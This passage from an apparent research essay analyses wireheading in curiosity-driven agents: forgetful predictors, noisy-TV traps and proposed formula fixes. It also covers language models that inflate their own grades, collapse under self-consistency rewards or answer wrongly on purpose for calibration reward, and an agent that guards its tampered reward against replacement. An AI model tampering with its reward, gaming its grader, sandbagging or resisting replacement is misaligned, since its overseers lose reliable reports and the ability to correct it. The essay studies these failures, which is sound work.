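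An agent with a perfect predictor would get no reward for visiting a new corridor, so the reward there depends on what the predictor has not yet learned. But the agent did not cause this gap in learning, and visiting the corridor fills it. An agent would be exploiting the path through θ if it kept its predictor from learning something learnable, or made it forget something it had learned.

### Two rooms and a forgetful predictor

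Suppose a predictor forgets each room as soon as the agent leaves it. Its error is 1 when the agent arrives and halves with each consecutive step the agent spends there. If the agent stays in one room, its total reward never exceeds 2, as in the corridor. If it walks back and forth between two rooms, the error returns to 1 on every arrival, so the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever.

| Step | Error reward for staying | Total | Error reward for alternating | Total |
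|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 1.938 | 1 | 5 |

Nothing in these rooms is random. If the predictor remembered what it learned, the agent could collect a reward of at most 2 from each room, or 4 in total, however it moved between them. Any reward beyond 4 comes from the agent leaving a room, which makes the predictor forget what it learned there.

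A reward for learning progress does not prevent this. Each visit lowers the error from 1 to 0.5, so alternating gives a progress reward of 0.5 per step forever, while staying gives 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 in total. The predictor does learn at every step, but it learns the same thing each time. The loop would earn no reward if the designer measured progress over both rooms at once, because the error in the room the agent enters falls by 0.5 while the error in the room it left rises by 0.5.

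This case fits the term "wireheading" better than the television does. Designers rely on the intrinsic reward for a given place going down over time, a condition that Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) state in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*. The alternating agent makes this condition fail by influencing the settings of its reward function, which is how Everitt and colleagues define reward-function tampering. With the television, the prediction-error formula gives too much reward for static from the start, whereas here it gives the right reward for the first visit to each room and goes wrong only because of how the agent moves.

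On the other hand, the designer built a predictor that forgets, and the agent only walks from room to room, which an explorer must be free to do. Whether the loop is tampering or gaming depends on whether the designer required the agent not to make the predictor forget, a condition most designers have probably never considered.

### Whether training could teach the loop

Ordinary training would easily find the loop between the two rooms. The agent only has to leave whichever room it is in, which takes no memory or planning. Leaving gives a reward of 1 on the next step and staying gives at most 0.5, so even an algorithm that counted only the next reward would learn to leave.

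The agent has to look further ahead if it must give up some reward before it benefits from forgetting. Suppose an empty cupboard, which the predictor always forecasts perfectly, replaces one of the rooms. Stepping into the cupboard gives a reward of 0 but makes the predictor forget the room, so alternating now gives rewards that repeat 1, 0, 1, 0. An algorithm that counts only the next reward would keep the agent in the room, where the reward stays above 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, staying is worth about 1.98 and alternating about 50. An algorithm that credits an action with the rewards that follow it could therefore teach the agent to visit the cupboard.

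Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners discover that they can influence their own future data. Their main example is a news recommender that is rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can increase its reward by learning to predict better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call an incentive hidden if even a learner with unlimited ability and experience would act on it no more often than chance.

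In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gives 0.5 more on the current step than cooperating does, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward on the next step. The algorithm counts only the current reward, so the agent should defect. Agents with an ordinary learning algorithm almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, because those that happened to cooperate earned more reward over time and were copied more often.

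The incentive sometimes affected the agent's behaviour even without such an outer loop. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so its estimate of the value of cooperating now wrongly included the benefit of having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues did not study curiosity, but their results suggest where to look for the problem. The predictor is trained to reduce its current error, so it should not learn to keep its predictions poor to raise the agent's reward. The policy, however, is trained on a sum of future rewards, some of which depend on how the predictor has changed in the meantime. This sum usually stops at the end of the episode, although the predictor carries over into the next one. An outer loop that compared agents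 across many episodes and kept those with the most intrinsic reward would not have this limit. It might well select agents whose predictors learn badly, for instance because their learning rate is too high.

### Forgetting in real agents

Neural networks do forget in roughly this way. Training on new examples can overwrite what a network learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To look for this, Hwang and colleagues trained an agent that uses random network distillation, in which a predictor learns to reproduce the output of a second network whose settings are random and fixed. The predictor's error on an observation is the intrinsic reward. The agent played the Atari game James Bond, where every episode opens with the same image. The reward for that image kept rising throughout training, when it should have fallen towards zero.

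Hwang and colleagues also replayed one recorded episode to the predictor at several stages of training. Its error on scenes where the player was about to die fell between 20 million and 60 million frames, then rose again by 100 million. By then, the agent was more often reaching an ocean level with a different background and new enemies, and they suspect that training on this level had overwritten what the predictor had learned about the earlier scenes.

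To isolate the cause, they let an agent move at random on a 10-by-10 grid and barred it from returning to its starting square. When every episode lasted 200 steps, the predictor's error on the starting square fell. When the episodes gradually grew longer, the error rose, because the predictor trained on other squares for longer and longer before it saw the starting square again.

Even slight forgetting can ruin exploration. Hwang and colleagues showed this with a reward based on visit counts, which let them set the rate of forgetting exactly. In a task with six connected rooms, an agent with accurate counts reached an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. When the counts shrank by 0.1 per cent at every iteration, the task reward stayed close to zero.

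Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Never Forget*, describe an agent that seems to have gone back for the renewed reward. They trained it on the Doom task with the learned features of Pathak and colleagues. After about 10 million steps, its performance dropped sharply just as its intrinsic reward suddenly rose. They conclude that the agent had forgotten paths it had visited and was exploring them again as if they were new. The evidence is indirect, since prediction error could rise for other reasons, but the timing is consistent with their conclusion.

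Researchers can reduce the predictor's forgetting by storing old examples and continuing to train it on them, as *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) does. Hwang and colleagues instead store whole predictors and reuse each one when the agent returns to a similar place.

Going back to a forgotten place is sometimes useful. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes a simulated robot that divides its time among several tasks according to its learning progress. In one run, while practising other tasks, the robot forgot one it had mastered. The learning-progress signal for that task rose, and the robot returned to it. A designer would want this, provided the robot can eventually remember all the tasks at once. Returning becomes a trap only if relearning one task always erases another, as in the example of the two rooms.

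These studies show that predictors forget and that forgetting raises the reward for old places, but not that any agent had learned to make its predictor forget. In the grid experiment the agent moved at random, and in James Bond the player cannot turn back within an episode. An agent that returns to an old corridor because it gives reward again looks much like one that left so that the reward would return. The cupboard could be used to tell them apart, since only an agent that had learned the value of forgetting would keep stepping into a place that gives no reward.

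### Scoring the future with the present predictor

Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy for reward-function tampering that they call current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for "reward function". They credit it to Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that can rewrite their own code. The agent evaluates its plans with the reward function it has now, not with the one it will have later. For a curious agent at step k, this changes the sum it tries to increase

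from Σ R(sₜ; θₜ) to Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

An agent that plans this way has no reason to visit the cupboard. After one step in the room, its present predictor has an error of 0.5 there and 0 in the cupboard. The agent uses these errors to value future steps, so staying is worth 0.5 on every step. Stepping into the cupboard and coming back is worth 0 on the next step and 0.5 after that, because the agent does not include the forgetting in its plan. An agent that foresaw the forgetting would go to the cupboard.

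The remedy does not stop the agent from alternating between two rooms. After a step in one room, the current predictor has an error of 0.5 there and 1 in the other room, so the agent moves. When it arrives, the errors swap and it moves back. The remedy removes the agent's incentive to make its predictor forget, but the alternation doesn't depend on that incentive, so the agent ends up with the same reward as one that still has it.

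Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the remedy, and the choice between them matters a great deal for a curious agent. In one, the agent ignores that its later actions will follow a different reward function. They show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function is private and state-based. Prediction error meets both requirements, so the agent has no such incentive even though its predictor is informative about the world.

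The other version takes later changes to its reward function into account, so it may try to protect the present one. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. For a curious agent, protecting the present reward function means keeping the predictor from learning. Judged by its present predictor, a new corridor may be worth 1 per step forever, but the agent would foresee that training there will make it lose interest and leave. It would then have a reason to block the training, which is the motive that the remedy is meant to remove. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent takes next, may take them into account.

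Neither version makes the television less attractive, because its reward is 0.3 per step under both the present predictor and a later one. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward adds up to 30.

The remedy changes how the agent values a new corridor. If the prediction error halves at each visit, the corridor is actually worth about 1.98, but the present predictor values it at 1 per step forever, or 100. An agent that somehow knew its predictor would fail there would leave the television and walk up to 119 familiar steps to reach it. The reward would drop below the agent's estimate as the error fell, but the agent would have explored the corridor. This could delay the trap considerably. Once the agent has learned everything within reach, though, only the television still gives a steady reward, and the agent settles there.

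### Language models that judge their own answers

Some developers now train language models on rewards that come from the models' own judgements. This avoids the cost of human graders, and the reward comes even more directly from the agent than a curiosity reward does.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting tested the simplest arrangement. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "self-grade" condition, the grade was the reward.

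On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the self-grade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition, so the model was badly overconfident even when its grade earned nothing, and rewarding the grade added about 0.37 to the inflation. Inflation in the self-grade condition was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because it is clearer there whether an answer is right. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 per cent of the problems right, so the two ways of earning reward, inflating grades and answering correctly, can coexist.

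Africa and Ting also prove that an agent does best by manipulating its reward if manipulation always gives the maximum of 1 and no honest action gives more than some lower amount. If honest actions give at most 0.2, manipulation is worth at least 0.8 more, whatever the discount factor. The proof assumes that manipulation is possible in every situation. A language model can always write a high grade, but a curious agent has to find or build a television. The model also sets its reward directly by writing a number, while a curious agent can't produce a large prediction error just by declaring one.

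Other researchers use a reward that the model cannot set with a single output. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the most common one. At first this worked almost as well as training with the correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems. On one large set of problems, accuracy began to fall after about 400 to 600 training steps, while the reward rose sharply. The model had started to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earned a high reward because its 32 answers to each problem agreed.

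In this experiment, the majority of the model's own answers determines which answers earn reward, so each update changes both the answers and the majority. This is the same path through θ, but it is more direct, because in most curious agents the policy and the predictor are separate networks, and the policy can affect the predictor only through the data it collects.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the early part of this process. If p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and training went as far as it could before the next vote, the new probability would be

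p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that the model gives 40 per cent of the time rises to 64 per cent, then 83, then 93. A real update moves only part of the way, but the direction is the same. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right. When He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, 25 in all, using its confidence as the reward, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct in only 3 cases. In the other 22, it made the model surer of what it already preferred.

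All five of the tested rewards, which were based on confidence or agreement, eventually made the model worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding the average certainty per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

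Only part of this depends on the changing judge. The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. A frozen copy of the original model would then give the same rewards, just as a perfect predictor would earn the same reward from static. In the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, the reward for giving one answer to every problem must have come from the change in the judge, because that strategy would have earned almost nothing under the original majority answers. In this respect the collapsed model resembles the agent with the forgetful predictor more than the agent at the television.

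The two kinds of agent also seek opposite things. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which rewards a model for its own certainty, notes that exploration methods mostly increase entropy, while its method reduces it. A model rewarded for certainty has no incentive to watch static. It most resembles Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which programs the delusion box to show the same image forever.

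A reward for accurate self-knowledge can also give a model a reason to do badly on purpose. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) studies models that state their confidence in each answer and are rewarded when it fits the result. Suppose the reward is 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and states a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.76 on average. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states a confidence of 0, it earns 1. An extra reward for correct answers removes this incentive for this model only if it is larger than 0.4.

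Tan and colleagues found that models trained under badly designed schemes of this sort exploited them selectively on practical datasets, and that schemes designed to remove the incentive were resistant to this. A model that answers wrongly gets something wrong that it could have got right, much as the agent in the cupboard gives up its predictor's knowledge of the room. The agent at the television doesn't give up any ability to predict the static, because it never had any.

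## Following the designer's objective, and what changing it cures

The agent at the television gives up nothing and breaks nothing, so one can also argue that it isn't a wirehead because it is following its designer's formula. The formula rewards prediction error, and the agent went where prediction error is highest. On this argument, a designer who dislikes the result should have rewarded something else. The dispute matters in practice because the fix for a bad formula is a better one, whereas the fix for an agent that interferes with its reward is better protection of the reward process.

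### What the designer asked for

The designer wanted the agent to learn, and it learns nothing from static. But a defender of the agent can accept this and still blame the designer, because a purpose left out of the formula cannot guide what the agent learns.

Following the designer's objective does not rule out tampering. The agent that switches its own reward settings on the rocks-and-diamonds grid plainly tampers, and it too maximises a number that a designer built it to maximise.

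An agent can follow the designer's original formula and still tamper with its reward process. The defender might answer that the agent on the grid raises the number without raising the quantity the formula defined, whereas at the television the gap between forecast and image really is as large as the reward indicates. But an agent that overwrites its predictor with one that always errs also produces a real gap, and hardly anyone would say that it has left its reward process alone.

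An experiment can test whether the fault lies in the formula for the intrinsic reward or in what the agent can reach. The experimenter replaces only the formula and keeps the agent's world, camera, actions and learning algorithm the same, including the television and its remote control. If the agent then leaves the television and explores, the fault was in the formula. Changing the formula would not fix an agent that can write any number over its reward, because it could overwrite the new formula's output as easily as the old one's.

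The test must meet two conditions. The new formula must not mention the television, because a penalty for watching it would end the fixation whatever the cause. The agent must also keep exploring, because an agent that gets no intrinsic reward ignores the television too. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) lists uncertainty and learning progress beside prediction error as quantities that curiosity can reward, so an agent can still be curious under a new formula.

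### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep prediction error as the reward but subtract the part that the agent expects to be noise. They call the result an aleatoric mapping agent. Its predictor produces two numbers for each pixel, a forecast f and a variance s, which estimates how widely the pixel will scatter around the forecast. If y is the value that the pixel then takes, the reward is the average over all pixels of

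(y − f)² − η × s

where the designer sets the weight η. The predictor learns both numbers by minimising

(y − f)² / 2s + (λ/2) log s

A large s shrinks the first term, so the predictor can reduce how much its errors add to the sum by treating them as noise. The second term penalizes a large s, with a weight λ that the designer also sets. With λ = 1, the sum is lowest when s equals the average squared error.

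On a screen of random black and white pixels, the squared error stays at 0.25 per pixel. The predictor also learns to set s to 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The agent can still watch the screen, but it no longer gets any reward for doing so.

The training does not distinguish true randomness from patterns that the predictor is too simple to learn. If a small network keeps failing to predict the digits of π, s rises to match its error and the agent stops getting reward for the digits too. This removes another trap, but it could also remove the reward for a pattern that the network would have learned with more time. In new places, the agent also depends on estimates of s for images unlike any it has trained on, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that such estimates may be unreliable.

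Their experiments come close to the test proposed above. In a grid world of four or six rooms, they gave agents an action that filled about half of the next observation with random values and did nothing else. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places once it had this action, while the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. Both agents had the same actions and the same kind of learning algorithm, although the researchers tuned the predictors' learning rates separately.

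The researchers then tested agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the next frame with photographs. With this action available, the aleatoric mapping agent did better than agents using plain pixel error, the learned features of Pathak and colleagues, or random network distillation. Without it, the last two methods did better than either pixel-based agent. In these games the researchers set η to 2, which gives a fully random pixel a reward of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the formula penalised noise instead of ignoring it.

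They also added the subtraction to the agent that had been driving in and out of the maze in Bank Heist. The new agent covered more of the maze but scored poorly, because it no longer committed the robberies that the trap had produced by accident. Whether this counts as a cure depends on whether the designer wanted exploration or points.

### Paying for improvement

Hou and colleagues return to Schmidhuber's proposal of 1991 and reward the agent for improving its predictor. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation. The second, the error model, predicts how badly the first would have done before its latest update. The reward is

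rⁱ = g(o, a) − log MSE

where MSE is the mean squared error of the current predictor on the new observation, and g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the logarithm of the previous predictor's error after observation o and action a. To train the error model, the program keeps a queue of recent errors, all made before the latest update.

For a television whose error stays at 0.3, the old and new errors are the same on average, so the reward averages zero. For a corridor whose error halves with each update, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, every time. If the agent visits a place once per update and the error model is accurate, the rewards from that place add up to

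log (first error / last error)

A screen whose error starts at 0.5 per pixel and settles at 0.25 therefore gives a total reward of about 0.69, however long the agent watches. As a side effect of the logarithm, a fall in error from 0.01 to 0.005 gives as much reward as a fall from 1 to 0.5, so an agent could collect a lot of reward by improving forecasts that are already nearly right.

Hou and colleagues prove a theorem that links this kind of reward to information gain. Let θ stand for the predictor's settings, with a prior distribution before the data D arrive and a posterior distribution afterwards. The information gain, IG, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. The theorem makes two assumptions:

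- The settings affect the probability of the data only through the mean squared error, so that log p(D | θ) = −c × log MSE(θ) + a constant, with c greater than 0.
- The updated settings θ_D fit the data at least as well as settings drawn from the posterior do on average. The settings with the best possible fit always meet this condition.

The reward in the theorem is the prior average of log MSE(θ) minus log MSE(θ_D). By the first assumption, c times this reward equals log p(D | θ_D) minus the prior average of log p(D | θ). By the second, log p(D | θ_D) is at least the posterior average of log p(D | θ). A standard inequality, Jensen's, says that the prior average of log p(D | θ) is at most log p(D). Putting these together gives

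c × rⁱ ≥ posterior average of log p(D | θ) − log p(D) = IG

and so rⁱ ≥ IG / c. The theorem adds that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero. The converse holds if different errors always give the data different probabilities.

Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but their theorem proves only a lower bound, which is weaker. The bound guarantees that the agent is rewarded when it learns, whereas escaping a trap requires that the reward be small when the agent learns little. Suppose c is 1, and the prior gives 99 per cent to settings with an error of 1 and 1 per cent to settings with an error of about 22,000. Data that rule out the bad settings yield an information gain of about 0.01, while the reward is 0.01 × log 22,000, or about 0.1. Larger errors in the bad settings would widen the gap without limit. The theorem also averages over possible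 settings of the predictor, whereas the program's error model averages over the recent errors of a single predictor. The case for the method therefore rests mostly on experiments.

The first experiment used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same image of a 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for the two kinds of pair were similar from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping method took about 400 steps, and until then its rewards differed enough to draw an agent towards the random pairs.

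The second was a simulated maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent's idle action replaced its view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both versions, with 1,434 for the wall and 1,340 for the photographs. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered places came first with 1,276, while the averages reported by Hou and colleagues imply about 1,269 for Learning Progress Monitoring. Since a wall of random pixels is unlikely to help an agent explore, the higher figure with the wall suggests that chance accounts for some differences of this size.

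The new formula's trade-off is clearer in the car-in-a-valley task. Without noise, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5 per cent of the possible states, less than four of the six rival methods did. With the control that freezes the car and produces random numbers, they still covered 67.0 per cent, more than any rival. The aleatoric mapping agent's coverage fell from 33.0 to 13.2 per cent, so subtracting the expected noise did not protect it here.

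In Atari games, Hou and colleagues added two idle actions that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Their method did best in four of six comparisons. With the noisy actions, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. Another method, which did best in Space Invaders without noise, lost its entire score in that game when the noisy actions were added. These agents also received the game's own points, which may have helped them leave the photographs.

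### Turning the bonus into a difference

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, take the task reward as the designer's real aim and ask when a bonus can distract from it. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, describes learning as a decision problem whose state includes everything the agent has observed so far. The value of such a state has two parts. The value of information is the extra task reward an ideal agent could expect because of what it has observed. The value of opportunity is what its present position would be worth if it had learned nothing. A curiosity bonus helps when it rises with the value of information. At a television, the bonus is large because the prediction error is large, but the value of information does not rise because nothing on the screen helps the agent earn more task reward.

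They define reward hacking as settling on behaviour that maximises the sum of task reward and bonus to the detriment of the task reward. They therefore call it reward hacking when an agent stays at the television for the bonus and never reaches the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the agent obtains the bonus, so it would also cover an agent that obtained it by tampering.

Their remedy is to pay the agent for changes in its situation. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number for how desirable the agent's situation is, and the bonus at each step is

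γ × φ(new situation) − φ(old situation)

Suppose the potential is 10 in front of the television and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. An agent earns a bonus of 9.9 for arriving at the television. Each further step there gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, and over an unlimited future these losses add up to 9.9 after discounting. An agent that leaves after one step loses 10, which is also 9.9 after discounting. The discounted bonuses sum to zero whatever the agent does, so the best policy depends only on the task reward.

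When an episode ends after N steps, one term, γᴺ times the final potential, does not cancel, so the agent might gain by finishing in a situation with a high potential. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this does no lasting harm if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the best policy with the bonus is almost as good at the task as the best policy without it.

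Prediction error doesn't qualify as a potential of this kind, because it rises when the agent looks at the television and falls when the agent looks away. Lidayan and colleagues therefore replace it with two potentials. The first is the error of a frozen model, which indicates how unfamiliar the agent's current location is. This error depends only on where the agent is, so an older theorem about such potentials applies to it. The second is the best accuracy the predictor has reached so far on a fixed set of examples, which watching static cannot keep raising.

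They tried this in a row of eight states with a task reward at the far end. Near the start, an action called "watch TV" moved the agent at random between two neighbouring states. With a large enough weight on prediction error, the agent reliably settled on watching and collected almost no task reward. With the two potentials, the same learning algorithm did not get stuck, and it found the task reward sooner than it did with no bonus. Switching to the potentials changes only the formula, as the test requires. However, they set the frozen model's errors by hand and made them largest in the far half of the row, where the task reward was, so the bonus also guided the agent towards that reward.

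The cure also requires a task reward. Without one, every policy earns the same total bonus over an unlimited future, so the agent has no lasting reason to prefer exploring to watching static. A designer who wants an agent to learn for the sake of learning would need one of the other formulas.

Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias (2024) develop the same idea in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, which gives a way to convert any bonus into a form that leaves the best policies unchanged. Lidayan and colleagues object that this conversion cancels the whole bonus at the end of each episode, as if what the agent had learned were then worthless. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports that ready-made conversions prevented agents from hacking their bonuses and sometimes sped up training. By Metoyer's account, *Minding Motivation* (Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and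 colleagues, 2025) measured how bonuses for rare visits, varied visits and curiosity each changed agents' behaviour in grid worlds, and found that a correction that leaves the best policy unchanged reduced some of the reward hacking.

### New pictures without end

Random network distillation was itself an attempt to change the formula. It rewards unfamiliar images instead of unpredictable changes, so a television that switches at random among a few pictures soon stops producing reward, but one with an endless supply of different pictures continues to produce it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues conclude from their tests with photographs that the method remains vulnerable to traps that hold many new images. Lidayan and colleagues describe an "infinite TV problem" for rewards based on visit counts, in which the television has unlimited channels, each unique and useless.

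Random photographs should not keep an agent watching if it subtracts noise or measures progress, because its predictor soon learns the average photograph and how much the others vary around it. But suppose each channel has its own simple pattern, which the agent can learn in a few minutes. An agent rewarded for learning progress then gets reward from every channel, forever. The agent learns something each time, so this is not a curiosity trap in the strict sense. Lidayan and colleagues would still count it as reward hacking if none of the patterns helped with the task, while a designer who wanted learning of any kind would have no objection. An agent whose predictor forgets could make the same endless progress by moving between only two rooms.

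Learning to ignore noise also takes time. Even the idealised knowledge-seeking agent has to examine an unfamiliar screen before it can dismiss it as noise, and the 400 training steps of the aleatoric mapping method are a delay of this kind. A single television delays the agent only briefly, but in a world with many different kinds of noise, each new kind might delay it again.

### An alarm and a display

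A formula can also fail when the agent knows exactly which part of its world is random. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the machine starts, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then switches its display off. In play mode, it does not reveal this, and the display stays on, showing a digit that the agent controls and a colour that depends on a fair coin. The agent hears the alarm in both modes and knows how the display works.

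Viteri and colleagues compare inspecting with playing by asking which experiences an agent could reconstruct from its record. Inspection is strictly better as exploration, because an agent that inspected can toss its own coin to produce a display record just like the one it missed. If it had played instead, it could not reconstruct the missing answer, since an alarm could still ring after any period of silence.

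In their example, the agent gives a probability of one half to an alarm that never rings, and each further unit of delay is half as likely as the one before. The expected rewards are then as follows:

| Quantity | Inspection | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal at the start | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Surprisal from each later display reading | 0 | 1 bit |
| Surprisal from the alarm, in total | 1 bit | 2 bits |
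| Information gain at the start | 1 bit | 0 |
| Information gain from the alarm, in total | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises surprisal chooses to play at every discount factor below 1. An agent rewarded for rare observations also chooses to play if it counts rewards over at least 64 steps. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later. An agent rewarded for empowerment makes the same choice because only the active display responds to its buttons.

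Information gain does better, but only because of discounting. Both choices eventually yield 2 bits, but inspection yields one of those bits sooner, so an agent that values early rewards more will inspect. Without discounting, the two choices score the same.

How a formula measures learning also matters. In another of their examples, there are 16 equally likely worlds, and the agent can learn either four facts at once or three of the four one after another. Information gain gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. A reward equal to the total change in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second (1 for each fact), so an agent with that reward chooses to learn less. Under Schmidhuber's later idea of rewarding progress in compressing past observations, the agent's best policy can also miss information, at least if the designer fixes the compression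 scheme before knowing which worlds are possible.

Viteri and colleagues calculated the best possible policies, so the formulas caused all of these failures, not weak training or tampering. They also constructed a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, but proved that no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy, even in one case with only two possible worlds. A designer can replace a bad formula with a better one, but no usable formula is likely to capture everything the designer means by exploration.

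### The same test on agents that tamper

Changing the formula can cure tampering, so a cure does not prove that the agent at the television was not tampering. Metoyer's agents, which could reset their simulated needs, are an example. He left the reset action in place and subtracted a small penalty from the reward whenever an agent used it. With no penalty, 1 of 20 training runs solved the task. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 did, and with a penalty of 0.1 or 1, all 20 did, although at 0.1 the agents in 7 of the runs still used the reset at least once per episode on average.

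This cure works differently from those for the television. Metoyer penalized one particular action, which he could do because he already knew it was the problem. The formulas for noise and learning progress contain no term specific to televisions. They weaken or end the fixation because they measure learning better than prediction error does. Under the first condition of the test, a penalty on the reset action does not count.

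In a later experiment, improving the formula for its normal purpose, without knowledge of the exploit, gave no protection against it. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a search program and 1,560 training runs to find needs whose relief helped agents learn two tasks. The selected reward also helped on a third task that the search had never used. He then retrained agents with this reward on one of the original tasks and added a free reset action, which gave them direct access to the needs that the formula reads. Their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with no intrinsic reward.

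Metoyer's results also show a limit of the potentials used by Lidayan and colleagues. A proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged does not help an agent whose training stops far short of that policy. Metoyer's original reward was the drop in total need from one step to the next, which is nearly a difference of potentials. An agent could never collect more relief than the needs it started with, yet his agents never learned to solve the task, which would have earned them more reward.

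The test does not distinguish static caused by a loose camera cable from static on a television, because it detects only whether the formula rewards noise, not where the noise comes from. Learning Progress Monitoring gives no reward, on average, for static that the predictor cannot improve on, whatever its source. Changing the formula would therefore remove the reward for both, although the loose cable is reward-input tampering by the definition of Everitt and colleagues and the television probably is not.

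The new formulas do not, however, stop an agent from raising its reward by overwriting its predictor, because they also depend on networks inside the agent. An agent with the aleatoric mapping reward could install a predictor whose forecasts are always far off and whose stated variance is tiny. An agent with Learning Progress Monitoring could replace its error model with one that always outputs 1,000, and would then receive a reward of about 1,000 at every step while learning nothing. Changing the formula again would not help as long as the agent could overwrite whatever the new formula depends on.

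## How much harm a fixated agent can do

The third argument against calling the agent at the television a wirehead is that it does less harm. It wastes its own time, and anyone who notices can switch the television off. A capable agent that has tampered with its reward process has a reason to stop people from undoing the change, and may take resources from them to do so. The theoretical case that capable tamperers are dangerous is good. The claim that an agent at a television is harmless is weaker, because it depends on the agent planning badly.

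### Why a tamperer would guard its reward

In the first half of Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box, nothing can happen to the agent, so it risks nothing by using the box. The second half addresses survival by placing the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and change it. The agent can then lose its reward if something replaces its code.

To work out what such an agent would do, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it is not. They compare it with the reward-seeking agent in a simple case where the code can be either the original or a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action forever and sets the box to output 0. While the original code runs, the reward-seeking agent programs the box to report a reward of 1. If the simpleton takes over, the reward drops to 0. The two agents' utilities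 therefore match at every step, so both have the same best policy.

This argument covers an agent that already knows how its world works, and Ring and Orseau only expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way. The argument also requires that the agent can still see the real world while the box falsifies its reward, because otherwise it could not notice threats. Even then, an agent that tries to survive need not harm anyone. Ring and Orseau mention hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways a goal-seeking agent might find a safe place to use the box.

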